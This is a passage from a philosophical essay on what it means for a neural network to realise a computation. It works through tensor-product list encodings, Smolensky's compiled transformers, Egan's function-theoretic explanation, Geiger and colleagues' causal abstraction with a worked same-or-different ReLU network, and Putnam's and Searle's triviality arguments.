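Weiskopf himself doubts that this can be done for brains. Psychologists distinguish memory for general facts, for particular events and for one's own life, but brain imaging by Burianova and colleagues found a common network of areas at work in retrieving all three. If the same areas take part in many functions, and what each area contributes depends on what the others are doing, the realisations of those functions may be too entangled to separate. Weiskopf thinks psychological models could still describe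 something real in that case. For him it is enough that researchers can change behaviour in specific ways by manipulating a model's elements, even if those elements don't each correspond to a part of the brain. So he doesn't think psychology has to wait until someone meets the demand he sets out.

We can use a smaller system to check whether entanglement prevents an explanation. The left column of our square mixes both letters, so no cell there belongs to either one. We can still say exactly how the square holds a list.

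### How numbers can hold an ordered list

The simplest way to represent several things in one vector is to choose a vector for each and add them up. McCoy and colleagues give an example in which "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. Cognitive scientists call the problem of how a network ties each item to its place the binding problem. A network could use a separate, unrelated vector for each combination, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, but McCoy and colleagues doubt that large language models do this, because they would have to learn an enormous number of vectors.

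In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed another solution, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of items, called fillers, each paired with the place it occupies, called its role. In the fraction 3/7, the fillers are 3 and 7, and the roles are numerator and denominator. Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers called the outer product. We then add the grids to represent the whole structure.

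Take a two-letter list with these vectors:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad \text{first}=(1,\,0),\quad \text{second}=(1,\,1)$$

The list A B then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

where the first grid is A bound to first place and the second is B bound to second place. The sum is the square at the start of this section.

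We can get the letters back by multiplying each row of the square by a suitable vector, number by number, and adding up the products in each row. Smolensky calls this unbinding. With (1, −1), the top row gives 4 − 3 = 1 and the bottom row gives 3 − 1 = 2, which is A. With (0, 1), the rows give 3 and 1, which is B.

Multiplying (1, −1) by the role for first place gives 1, and multiplying it by the role for second place gives 1 − 1 = 0. It therefore keeps whatever is in first place and cancels whatever is in second place, and (0, 1) does the opposite. Vectors that unbind exactly exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a combination of the others. If both places had the role (1, 0), the lists A B and B A would both give the square with rows (4, 0) and (3, 0), and the order would be lost.

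### Why a matrix product reverses the list

Replacing the right column with the left column minus the right is the same as multiplying the square on the right by a fixed matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

We can check that the result encodes B A. Binding B to first place gives the grid with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), and binding A to second place gives the grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Their sum is the square on the right.

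One example could be a coincidence, so we need a proof for all letters. Let *f* and *g* be any two filler vectors, written as columns, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the role vectors for first and second place, written as rows. The list with *f* first and *g* second is

$$M = f r_1 + g r_2$$

Call the fixed matrix *P*. Multiplying the roles by it gives

$$r_1P=(1,0)\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=(1,1)=r_2,\qquad r_2P=(1,1)\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=(1,0)=r_1$$

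It follows that

$$MP = f(r_1P)+g(r_2P)=f r_2+g r_1$$

which is the list with *g* first and *f* second. The proof uses nothing about *f* and *g*, so it holds for every pair of letters, including letters that nobody has tried. It also tells us why the process works: the matrix exchanges the two roles and never touches the fillers.

The same explanation is simpler in terms of the columns. With these roles, the left column is always the sum of the two letters and the right column is always the second letter. Subtracting the right column from the left therefore leaves the first letter, which the process writes where the other one was.

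The proof defines the terms that the low-level description lacked. "The symbol in first place" is the vector we get by unbinding with (1, −1). The two positions hold the same symbol when both unbindings give the same vector, which for this encoding happens exactly when the left column is twice the right. The list A A, for example, has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 2). Someone who saw only the numbers could notice that one column is double the other, but would have no reason to take this to mean that the two symbols are the same.

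The construction works for lists of any fixed length, provided the role vectors are linearly independent. A single matrix is not enough when the length varies. If we count positions from the left, the first letter of a two-letter list must move to second place, but the only letter of a one-letter list must stay in first place. Multiplication by a fixed matrix treats "Q in first place" the same way whatever else the list contains, so it can't do both. The letter reverser of McCoy and colleagues handles lists of one to six letters, so this proof cannot fully explain how it works.

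In a trained network, the numbers would also look far less tidy. McCoy and colleagues use a variant in which the summed grid *x* passes through a further transformation, *Wx* + *b*, which can stretch, rotate and shift it. As long as this loses no information, a network could undo the transformation, exchange the roles and apply the transformation again, and the proof would still go through. Two networks might then share almost no numerical details and reverse lists for the same reason. A list of interactions would be different for each of them, while the account of the realisation would be the same. (Whether trained networks in fact use such encodings is an empirical matter.)

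### Compiling symbols into a network

With their Transformer Production Framework, Smolensky and colleagues tried something much larger than reversing two letters. Transformers are the type of network behind most large language models. At each position in a text, a transformer produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, and this determines which values it brings over.

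Their framework concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from an example in its input without any change to its weights. Suppose the input pairs "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)", and then gives "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The right continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". Smolensky and colleagues mostly use meaningless strings of symbols, to make sure that success comes from following the pattern. A model given "twice x" paired with "x x" might continue correctly just by relying on the meaning of "twice". They want the same behaviour even if "thrice" replaces "twice", although "x x" would then contradict the word's meaning.

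They describe the system at several levels:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Function | Which continuation belongs to which input |
| Higher algorithmic level | A program in a symbolic language, PSL, made of condition-action rules |
| Lower algorithmic level | A program for the QKV Machine, a symbolic version of a transformer |
| Implementation | The weight matrices of a transformer that uses only a discrete form of attention |

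A rule in PSL checks whether certain variables have certain values and, if so, writes values into other variables. Smolensky and colleagues kept the rules this weak so that complex behaviour would have to come from their interaction and a network could implement each rule exactly. They wrote compilers that translate a PSL program into the weights of a transformer. They also showed that the framework is Turing-universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

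This meets the demand for an account of realisation on a large scale. Each step down has a general rule for turning the symbolic description into a more network-like one, and a reason why the translation preserves what the program does. The weights alone would not be such an account, because the translation and the reasons it is correct are what make the network intelligible.

But Smolensky and colleagues designed this network by hand, guided by Richard Feynman's remark "what I cannot create, I do not understand". Its attention also differs from that of standard transformers. A trained transformer could produce the same continuations in a quite different way, so for trained models they offer the framework only as a source of hypotheses precise enough to test.

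### Whether the demand ever ends

The demand to explain the relation between two levels applies only to the step between them. It doesn't require a further explanation for each explanation, down to fundamental physics, so a field may still end its explanations at the same level as before.

A harder version concerns the account itself. Suppose we explain why the square holds a list by saying that we can recover each letter by its place. If we must then explain why recovering letters by their places makes something a list, there seems to be no end to the explanations, and if we needn't, a critic may ask why we didn't stop earlier. Zangwill (1997), in *Explaining Supervenience*, replies to Horgan and Mark Timmons that some supervenience relations are brute, meaning that nothing further explains them. One could say the same about the relation between the square and the list.

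For computations, though, the explanation can naturally stop once it shows that the mechanism satisfies a definition. Programmers define a two-item list by what one can do with it. One must be able to build it from any two items and get each of them back. Reversing the list means building a new one with the recovered items in the opposite order. Anything that satisfies this definition can serve as a two-item list, and there is no further fact about lists to discover. A few lines of algebra prove that the square satisfies it.

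For the same reason, it would be premature to call the relation brute. A relation is brute only if nothing explains it, and a short proof explains this one. Zangwill's examples are moral and mental, where it is much harder to say in other terms what "good" or "pain" requires. He objects that the explanations Horgan and Timmons ask for are semantic, and criticises their attempt to explain the dependence of the mental on the physical in that way. Such an objection has less force against "list" or "addition", which have exact definitions, but it could apply to networks that we describe as detecting sarcasm or understanding a question. If nobody can say exactly what such a computation is, it is unclear what we would have to prove to show that a network carries it out.

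### Whether a proof can explain what a mechanism does

Mechanists hold that explanations reveal the causal structure of a system. The equation *MP* = *fr*₂ + *gr*₁ reveals none, and it would be true even if there were no networks. So one can accept the proof but deny that it belongs in a mechanistic explanation.

We also can't just answer that the proof lets us derive the reversal, because a derivation doesn't always explain its conclusion. For decades, philosophers of science treated explanation as derivation from laws, but Cummins notes in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* that this account faces so many counterexamples that few now defend it. In a famous one, which his 1975 paper mentions, we can derive a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

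The case of the square has the same awkward feature. We derived the reversal from the fact that the process multiplies by *P*. But we can also go the other way. Every square of four numbers is the encoding of exactly one pair of vectors, so if a process reverses every such pair under this encoding, it must have the same effect as multiplying by *P*. The algebra works equally well in both directions. Yet the process reverses lists because of what it does to the columns, and it would be odd to say that it does this to the columns because it reverses lists. (A designer might have chosen the process for that reason, but this would explain its origin.)

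So the direction of the explanation has to come from the mechanism. The claims that the system encodes letters in this way and then performs this subtraction are causal, and we can test them by intervening on the system. Without them, the algebra would not be about any system. We still need the proof to get from these claims to the capacity we wanted to explain, because they establish what the system does to the numbers but not why that reverses a list.

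A mechanist can accept all this by treating the algebra as a description of the mechanism's organisation, but then a list of components and interactions isn't enough. A stricter mechanist may insist that the explanation is the mechanism itself and that a proof only helps people to understand it. The two sides can agree on every fact about the square and still disagree about what the word "explanation" covers.

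### Explaining a capacity by the function computed

Egan challenges this view in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*. She argues that we can explain a cognitive capacity by naming the mathematical function a system computes, even without an account of how the brain realises the computation.

One of her examples is the control of eye movements. People can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must store the position of the eyes. In a model by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, a network in the brainstem receives brief signals about eye velocity and integrates them, or adds them up, to give the current position. Every unit in the network connects to every other, and any unit can receive input. Only the network as a whole represents an eye position. When a signal arrives, the network moves away from its resting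 state and settles into a new one. The resting states form a line, each point of which represents one position of the eyes.

Egan uses this case against a requirement that the philosopher David Kaplan proposed for explanatory models. Kaplan holds that a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between components. In Seung's model, eye position corresponds to a state of the whole network rather than to one of its components. The model therefore fails the requirement as Egan reads it, but she thinks the model explains why the eyes stay still.

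Egan thinks the explanation works because we understand integration independently of brains. Someone who learns that a device integrates can predict its output for untested inputs. The function must also suit the environment. In Shimon Ullman's theory, the visual system works out an object's three-dimensional shape from three views of four points on it, by computing the one rigid arrangement that fits all three views. This helps an animal to see only because most objects stay rigid as they move. Egan compares such explanations with everyday ones, such as explaining a forest fire by saying that someone started it deliberately, without describing the chemistry of burning.

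Egan is probably right about this, but she is explaining something different. The brain's integration of velocity signals explains why the eyes stay still, but not why a network's settling onto a line of resting states amounts to integration. Egan doesn't claim otherwise, and she insists that a full explanation of cognition also needs an account of the realising mechanism.

Egan's own standard contains a demand that resembles the one in dispute. She requires a theorist to explain how computing the function constitutes, in the normal environment, the exercise of the cognitive capacity. The theorist has to cite the fact about rigid objects to show why computing rigid arrangements amounts to seeing shapes, and not just report that animals which do the first can also do the second. It is natural to ask for a similar explanation one level down, of how the network's activity relates to the function,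 though this is an inference from her view and not a claim she makes.

She also points out that the algebra of the square doesn't supply the term "miscalculation". If a hand overshoots a cup, we may say that the motor system miscalculated the distance. A description of physical states and their causes only records which state followed which, so it gives us no grounds for calling anything a miscalculation. Our proof has a similar limit. It shows which square would be the reversed list, so we can say that some other square isn't. But producing another square is a mistake only if the system was supposed to reverse the list, and the proof doesn't show that it was.

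Egan asks less of the realisation itself. On her account, a physical system adds if its states can be mapped to numbers so that going into the states for *n* and *m* always causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. A complete computational explanation specifies that mapping. For our square, a table could specify it, with a row for every two-letter list giving the four numbers before and after the subtraction. With 26 letters, the table would have 676 rows, all correct. It would show that the process reverses each list, but someone could confirm every row without finding out that the square's left column is the sum of the two letters.

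## The view that a causally faithful mapping is explanation enough

A table of inputs and outputs doesn't show how a network gets from one to the other. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two and then the third, or start with the last two, and get the same total. To find out which it does, we can run it on 4, 5 and 6 and copy the activation of one hidden unit into a run on 1, 3 and 5. If that unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, it now holds 9 instead of 4, so the output should rise from 9 to 14. If it holds the sum of the last two, the output should be 12.

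When a network keeps passing such tests, its parts play the same causal roles as the parts of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues base their account of realisation on this idea. They hold that a system realises a computation if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, perhaps after we re-describe the system's variables. This requires more than a list of interacting components, because someone has to say which states of the system correspond to which states of the algorithm. But the mapping only has to be correct, so the account doesn't require a proof like the one that explained the square of numbers.

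### From automata to causal models

Early accounts of realisation required only a mapping from the states of a physical system to the states of a computational model, such that the system's states follow one another as the model specifies. Such mappings turned out to be easy to find, which suggested that the requirement was too weak. In 1996 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a stricter account based on what he called combinatorial state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of values, whereas the state of an ordinary finite automaton has no parts. To realise a combinatorial state automaton, a system must divide into suitable parts, and the causal relations among those parts must have the same structure as the automaton's rules.

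In 1983 the psychologist David Premack introduced a task in which someone sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one. It is no for two diamonds and two different faces. Psychologists have used the task to test for abstract thought because it involves a relation between relations.

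A small circuit can do this for objects that we write as 0 or 1:

$$B_1=[A_1=A_2],\qquad B_2=[A_3=A_4],\qquad C=[B_1=B_2]$$

A bracketed statement has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The circuit has seven variables with two values each, so it has 128 possible states. If the circuit is treated as an ordinary automaton, a physical system needs only 128 states that follow one another in the right order to implement it. On Chalmers's account, the system must also have parts that correspond to the variables and affect one another as the variables do.

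Geiger and colleagues use causal models to define "affect one another as the variables do" exactly. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value, usually from the values of other variables. The three equations above, together with four inputs, form a causal model. Running the model means working out all its values from the inputs. We intervene on a variable by replacing its rule with a constant. If we set B₂ to 1, for example, it stays at 1 whatever A₃ and A₄ are.

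### When two models match

Suppose we have a network and an algorithm, both written as causal models, and we intervene on the network. We can get from there to a state of the algorithm in two ways. We can run the altered network and translate its final state into the algorithm's terms, or we can translate the intervention first, carry it out on the algorithm and run that. The models match if both ways always lead to the same state. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

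$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where 𝓛 is the low-level model, 𝓗 is the high-level one, and *i* is any of the interventions on 𝓛 that we have decided to consider. The map τ translates states, and ω translates interventions.

This condition allows many kinds of translation. Constructive abstraction is a special case in which we sort the low-level variables into groups that don't overlap and translate each group into one high-level variable. Some low-level variables may correspond to no high-level variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that we can always build such a translation in three steps: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that make no difference at the higher level.

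### A network that realises the circuit

Geiger and colleagues give a small ReLU network that does this for the same-or-different circuit. It takes four numbers and has two hidden layers of four units each. We can write its weights out in full:

$$\begin{aligned}
h_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), & h_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\\
h_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4), & h_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)
\end{aligned}$$

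$$\begin{aligned}
k_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4), & k_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2),\\
k_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2), & k_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(k_1+k_2-0.99\,k_3-0.99\,k_4)$$

The mapping from the network to the circuit is short:

| Circuit variable | Network units | How to translate |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ to A₄ | x₁ to x₄ | Keep the value |
| B₁ | h₁ and h₂ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
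| B₂ | h₃ and h₄ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y is zero or less, otherwise 0 |

The four units of the second hidden layer correspond to nothing in the circuit.

On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both pairs match, so the circuit outputs 1. Suppose we set the first two hidden units to (1, 0), the values they would have if the first pair were 1 and 0. The corresponding intervention on the circuit sets B₁ to 0. Since B₂ is still 1, the circuit's output changes to 0, and the network's output should too.

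| Run | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same input, with h₁ and h₂ set to 1 and 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Input (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The answer does change. Both pairs differ in the input (1, 0, 0, 1), which shows why the minus signs in the output weights matter. At least one version of the paper's text gives these weights as 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99, without the minus signs. With those weights, *y* would be 1.98 for this input, and the network would give the wrong answer for all four inputs in which both pairs differ. The formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger version of the network has the minus signs, and with them the answer is right in every case.

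### Testing every case and knowing why

The network is small enough to test completely. On its sixteen inputs, the first two hidden units are always in one of three states, (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and so are the other two. We can leave each pair alone or set it to one of its three states, which gives sixteen combinations for each input and 256 runs in all. The network and the circuit match on every run.

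In the larger version, each object is one of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to choose an input and then take the state of each of the two intermediate variables from another input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues supply code that verifies the match. Someone could run such code, see no mismatches, and know that the network realises the algorithm without having any idea why.

For the small network, the reason is an identity:

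$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)=|x-y|$$

The two differences are negatives of each other. ReLU turns the negative difference into zero and keeps the positive one, so the sum is the distance between the two numbers. This distance is zero exactly when the numbers are equal.

Let *p* be the distance between the first two inputs and *q* the distance between the other two. Then *h*₁ + *h*₂ = *p* and *h*₃ + *h*₄ = *q*. The second hidden layer uses the same identity again, on the distances themselves, so *k*₁ + *k*₂ = |*p* − *q*|. The output is therefore

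$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q|-0.99(p+q)\big)$$

If both pairs match, *p* and *q* are zero, and so is *y*. If only one pair differs, one distance is zero and the other is a positive number *d*, so *y* is *d* − 0.99*d*, or 0.01*d*, which is above zero. If both pairs differ, *p* and *q* are both 1, the expression in the brackets is −1.98, and ReLU makes *y* zero.

The formula also shows why the 0.99 is needed. With inputs of 0 and 1, |*p* − *q*| would be enough. But suppose the pairs are (1, 5) and (2, 3). They differ by 4 and 1, so |*p* − *q*| is 3, and without the correction the network would wrongly answer no. Subtracting 0.99 × 5 brings the total below zero again. In the larger version, arbitrary numbers represent the shapes, so two differing pairs will rarely differ by the same amount. We can also work out from the formula that the network gives the wrong answer when neither distance is zero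 but one is more than 199 times the other.

The example separates the three positions more clearly than the list reversers did. Someone who thinks an explanation need only describe interacting components can stop at the nine equations for the units. Someone who thinks a faithful mapping is enough will want the table of translations and the 256 matching runs. Someone who thinks we must explain how the mechanism realises the computation will also want the argument about distances.

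### Whether the mapping already contains the reason

The mapping explains more than a table of inputs and outputs would, because it shows that the network reaches its answer through two intermediate results, one for each pair. This helps explain why the network gets all sixteen inputs right, though it leaves open why each step works.

A defender of the mapping can answer this by mapping the network onto a more detailed algorithm. The unit *h*₁ is positive exactly when the first number is larger than the second, and *h*₂ is positive exactly when the second is larger. So the algorithm can check for both cases and count the numbers as the same if neither holds. This leaves almost nothing to explain, because two numbers are obviously equal if neither is larger than the other. Perhaps explaining why the network realises the computation is only a matter of refining the mapping until each step is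 obvious.

This is a good reply, but it works because we understood the network well enough to choose the more detailed algorithm, which the original mapping doesn't help us find. If we replace the weights of −0.99 with zeros, the same mapping still passes all 256 tests, even though the network now works for a different reason and no longer handles pairs like (1, 5) and (2, 3).

The mapping even picks out the wrong feature of the hidden units. It depends on whether *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal, but the rest of the network responds to their sum. This makes no difference on real inputs, because at least one of the two is always zero, so they are equal only when both are zero. But if we set both to 1 while the other pair matches, they are equal, so B₁ is 1 by the table's rule and the answer should be yes. Yet *p* is now 2, *y* is 0.02, and the network outputs no. Geiger and colleagues exclude such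 cases by limiting the maps to values that some input produces. This makes sense for testing, but a mapping can then pass every permitted test without identifying what the network responds to.

A post called *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* presses this objection with a simpler model. It has two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1. An intermediate variable copies the first input, the output copies the intermediate variable, and the second input has no effect on the output. We can still map this model onto a three-step chain whose first step corresponds to the second input, and the chain will match the model under every permitted intervention on the middle step. Anyone who relied on this mapping would think the second input causes the output. If the first input were 1 and the second were 0, they would predict an output of 0, but the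 output would be 1.

One reader replied that explanations should state the conditions under which they hold, in this case that the two inputs are equal. The post's author answered that this would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good one. That seems right, although the puzzle depends on strictly limiting what experimenters may do. If they could change the second input alone, they would discover that it has no effect. A mapping is probably only as informative as the interventions used to test it.

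### Changing the coordinates

In the network with the hand-written weights, each intermediate variable of the circuit has its own units. This is rare in trained networks. In the toy reverser, we found a component for the first letter only when we looked at a direction across two units, so the definition of realisation has to allow for such components.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a network with two hidden units that computes AND. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 0 or 1, and rounded to two decimals its hidden units are

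$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where the sum is 1.88. We might guess that *h*₁ holds the first input and *h*₂ the second. To test this, we run the network on (0, 1) but set *h*₁ to 0.60, its value on (1, 1). If the guess were right, the output would change to "true". But the sum is only 1.54, so the output stays "false".

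The guess fails only because we used the wrong axes. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so if we rotate the hidden layer back, its two coordinates are exactly *x*₁ and *x*₂. Setting the coordinate for *x*₁ to 1 and then restoring the original axes gives hidden activations of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network correctly outputs "true".

Geiger and colleagues call such a re-description a translation. It assigns exactly one new state to each old state and leaves none out, so it loses nothing and we can always reverse it. Their definition of realisation combines it with the grouping of variables. A system realises an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some admissible translation of the system. (They leave open which translations to admit, and without any limit nearly every network would realise nearly every algorithm.)

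They think translation is essential for trained networks, and their main evidence is the same-or-different task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a simple network on the task until it made no mistakes. They then used distributed alignment search, which starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm. The method gradually adjusts a rotation of a hidden layer, much as training adjusts a network, until swapping some of the rotated coordinates between inputs has the effects expected from the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls strategies like this "what-then-where", because researchers first decide what the algorithm might be and then look for where the network carries it out.

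Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that no grouping of single units matched the algorithm, but that after a rotation every interchange intervention did, giving an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They conclude that the trained network and the symbolic algorithm differ only in implementation.

The result is strong evidence that the network realises the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say that looking at the trained weights gives no insight into whether it does. The rotation settles that question, but it gives us nothing like the argument about distances. It is an array of numbers that an optimiser found, and a perfect score doesn't explain why the network's weights compute sameness in those coordinates.

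### A perfect match that needed correcting

Another experiment by Geiger, Wu and colleagues shows that a perfect match can leave much undecided. They fine-tuned a language model to predict whether the first sentence in a pair makes the second one true. The two sentences differ in a single word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. They proposed an algorithm with one intermediate variable, whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, and again found an alignment with 100% accuracy.

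When Geiger, Wu and colleagues looked further at this part of the model, they found that it held two separate representations, one for each word, so they describe it as a data structure that contains the two words. It would be natural to mistake it for a representation of entailment, because swapping it between inputs carries both words across. If later layers work out whether one word entails the other, the swap has exactly the same effect as swapping the entailment relation itself. In the same-or-different network, by contrast, they could not divide the representation of "these two are the same" into representations of the two objects.

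Both networks had passed the same kind of test with the same score, but only one had computed the relation where the mapping located it. A defender can fairly point out that causal analysis also revealed this difference, since a more detailed algorithm with a variable for each word would fit the language model too. This reply has the same weakness as before, because someone has to suspect that the first mapping isn't the one to stop at, even though it fits perfectly.

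A circuit that Geiger and colleagues invented is a harder test of their own definition. It computes *D*₁, whether the first pair match, and, separately, *D*₂, the answer to the whole task, in a single step from all four inputs. Its output copies *D*₂. No variable records whether the second pair match, but we can recover this by checking whether *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal, because *D*₂ is true exactly when both pairs match or neither does. Replacing *D*₂ with [*D*₁ = *D*₂] is a legitimate translation, and it turns the invented circuit into the original one.

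The interventions become odd, though. To imitate setting *B*₁ to 0, we have to fix *D*₁ at 0 and change the rule for *D*₂ so that *D*₂ encodes whether the third and fourth inputs differ. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really evaluate each pair and then compare the results. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this intuition, but they are inclined to say that the circuit does realise the algorithm, because the translation lets us control the circuit exactly as the algorithm predicts. They think the intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

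### What the inner states represent

When we say that a child solving the same-or-different task with faces is running this algorithm, we seem to imply that something in her head means "those two faces have the same expression". Geiger and colleagues think causal role can often explain why a state has that content. They use three conditions for saying that a state represents a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

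The variable *B*₂ meets all three. Its value normally indicates whether the second pair match, and the circuit needs it to get the right answer. If both faces are smiling and we set *B*₂ to 0, *B*₂ misrepresents them and the circuit gives the wrong answer. The hidden units *h*₃ and *h*₄ of the network then inherit this content, because together they play the role that *B*₂ plays in the circuit. Geiger and colleagues don't claim that causal role is all there is to content.

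They also assume that the inputs and outputs already mean something. This assumption is how their account handles the device that computes AND or OR depending on which voltage counts as 1. Geiger, Wu and colleagues write that the codes for a network's inputs and outputs follow from how people train and use it, while researchers must discover the codes for the states in between and check them by experiment. The mapping therefore determines whether a device computes AND, but only after people have fixed what its inputs and outputs mean.

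The condition about error causes more trouble. Imagine a network that matches the circuit except for one unequal pair, which puts it in the state that normally goes with equal pairs. We would like to say that it mistakes the two objects for the same. But we could also write a slightly different algorithm that includes this exception. The network matches the new algorithm perfectly, and according to that algorithm it has made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues accept that talk of error seems to require us to prefer an algorithm that fits less well, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the odd answer as a mistake. The match between interventions can't supply that preference. (This resembles Egan's point that a record of states and their causes contains no miscalculations.)

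### A relation between two models

The definition relates two mathematical objects, so, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, any precise claim that a brain realises a computation has to begin with a causal model of the brain. An artificial network already comes with such a model, since the weights and the rules for the units are its variables and mechanisms. For a brain, someone must first decide what the variables are and which changes count as interventions on them, and those decisions affect which algorithms the brain can turn out to realise.

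So the account doesn't extend to physical things. It can explain what it takes for the network's equations to realise the same-or-different circuit, but whether a computer's chip realises those equations is another question of the same kind. To answer it in this way, we would need a causal model of the chip, and Kuokkanen's observation that a description of currents contains no 0s and 1s would apply to that step too. Geiger and colleagues aren't hiding a gap, because their theory is about how a computation relates to a causal model, which physicists and engineers have to supply. But it will disappoint a mechanist who hoped that causal abstraction would connect computations directly to physical parts.

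### What counts as explaining

Geiger and colleagues treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. On their view, explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and gaining some control over it. A faithful mapping lets us do all of this in terms people understand. When the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, they find it "hard to imagine how we could demand more". They add that this is rarely the aim, and that we usually also want to know what the system will do in new situations, which can require a more restricted choice of mapping.

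In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond (2022) argues that computational explanations help cognitive scientists build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for, and that we can understand how these explanations do this without a metaphysical theory of what it is to compute. This is a reason to be content with causal structure, and it doesn't depend on any definition of realisation. If so, it may be a mistake to expect the people who build these models to explain the realising relation, though this is an inference from Richmond's view.

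Yet the standard that Geiger and colleagues adopt seems to support the demand for a reason when we apply it to the realisation itself. By that standard, explaining why the small ReLU network realises the same-or-different circuit requires saying what the realisation depends on and how it would change if the network were different. The mapping and the 256 matching runs concern the network as it is, so we can't learn from them which changes to its weights would destroy the match.

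The argument about distances shows which other weights would work. Suppose we replace both weights of −0.99 with *w*. If exactly one pair differs, the expression inside the output's ReLU is 1 + *w*, which must be above zero. If both pairs differ, it is 2*w*, which must not be above zero. With inputs of 0 and 1 and everything else unchanged, the network therefore realises the circuit exactly when *w* is greater than −1 and no greater than 0.

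## Whether such mappings are too easy to find

Geiger and colleagues leave open which translations of a network's states we may use before comparing it with an algorithm. If there is always some translation that makes a network match an algorithm, we learn very little about how the network works by finding a match. Philosophers raised the same worry about rocks and walls long before anyone raised it about neural networks.

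### A cup of tea that counts

Imagine a machine that reads a string of 0s and 1s and tracks whether it has seen an even or an odd number of 1s. It starts in the state "even", changes state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0. If it reads 1, 1, 0, 1, it goes through the states even, odd, even, even, odd.

Now suppose we measure the temperature of a cup of tea once a minute:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
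|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 80 | 74 | 69 | 65 | 61 |
| Label | even | odd | even | even | odd |

We can define "even" as being at 80, 69 or 65 degrees and "odd" as being at 74 or 61. The tea then goes through the machine's states in the right order. If a system realises a computation whenever some mapping matches its states, in order, to those of the computation, the tea has computed that 1, 1, 0, 1 contains an odd number of 1s.

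In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind to conclude that every ordinary physical object realises every finite automaton, at least if we ignore inputs and outputs. He assumed that an object is never in exactly the same total state twice, so no state needs two different labels. He argued from this result against the view that having a mind is just having the right functional organisation, because the result implies that a rock has every such organisation. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle claimed that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He concluded that observers assign computation to physical objects rather than discover it in them.

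### What would have happened otherwise

The usual reply is that the machine would have behaved differently with a different input. Given 1, 0, 0, 1, it would have ended in "even", but the tea would have cooled in the same way. A system realises a computation only if its states would also have followed the rules for other inputs and starting states.

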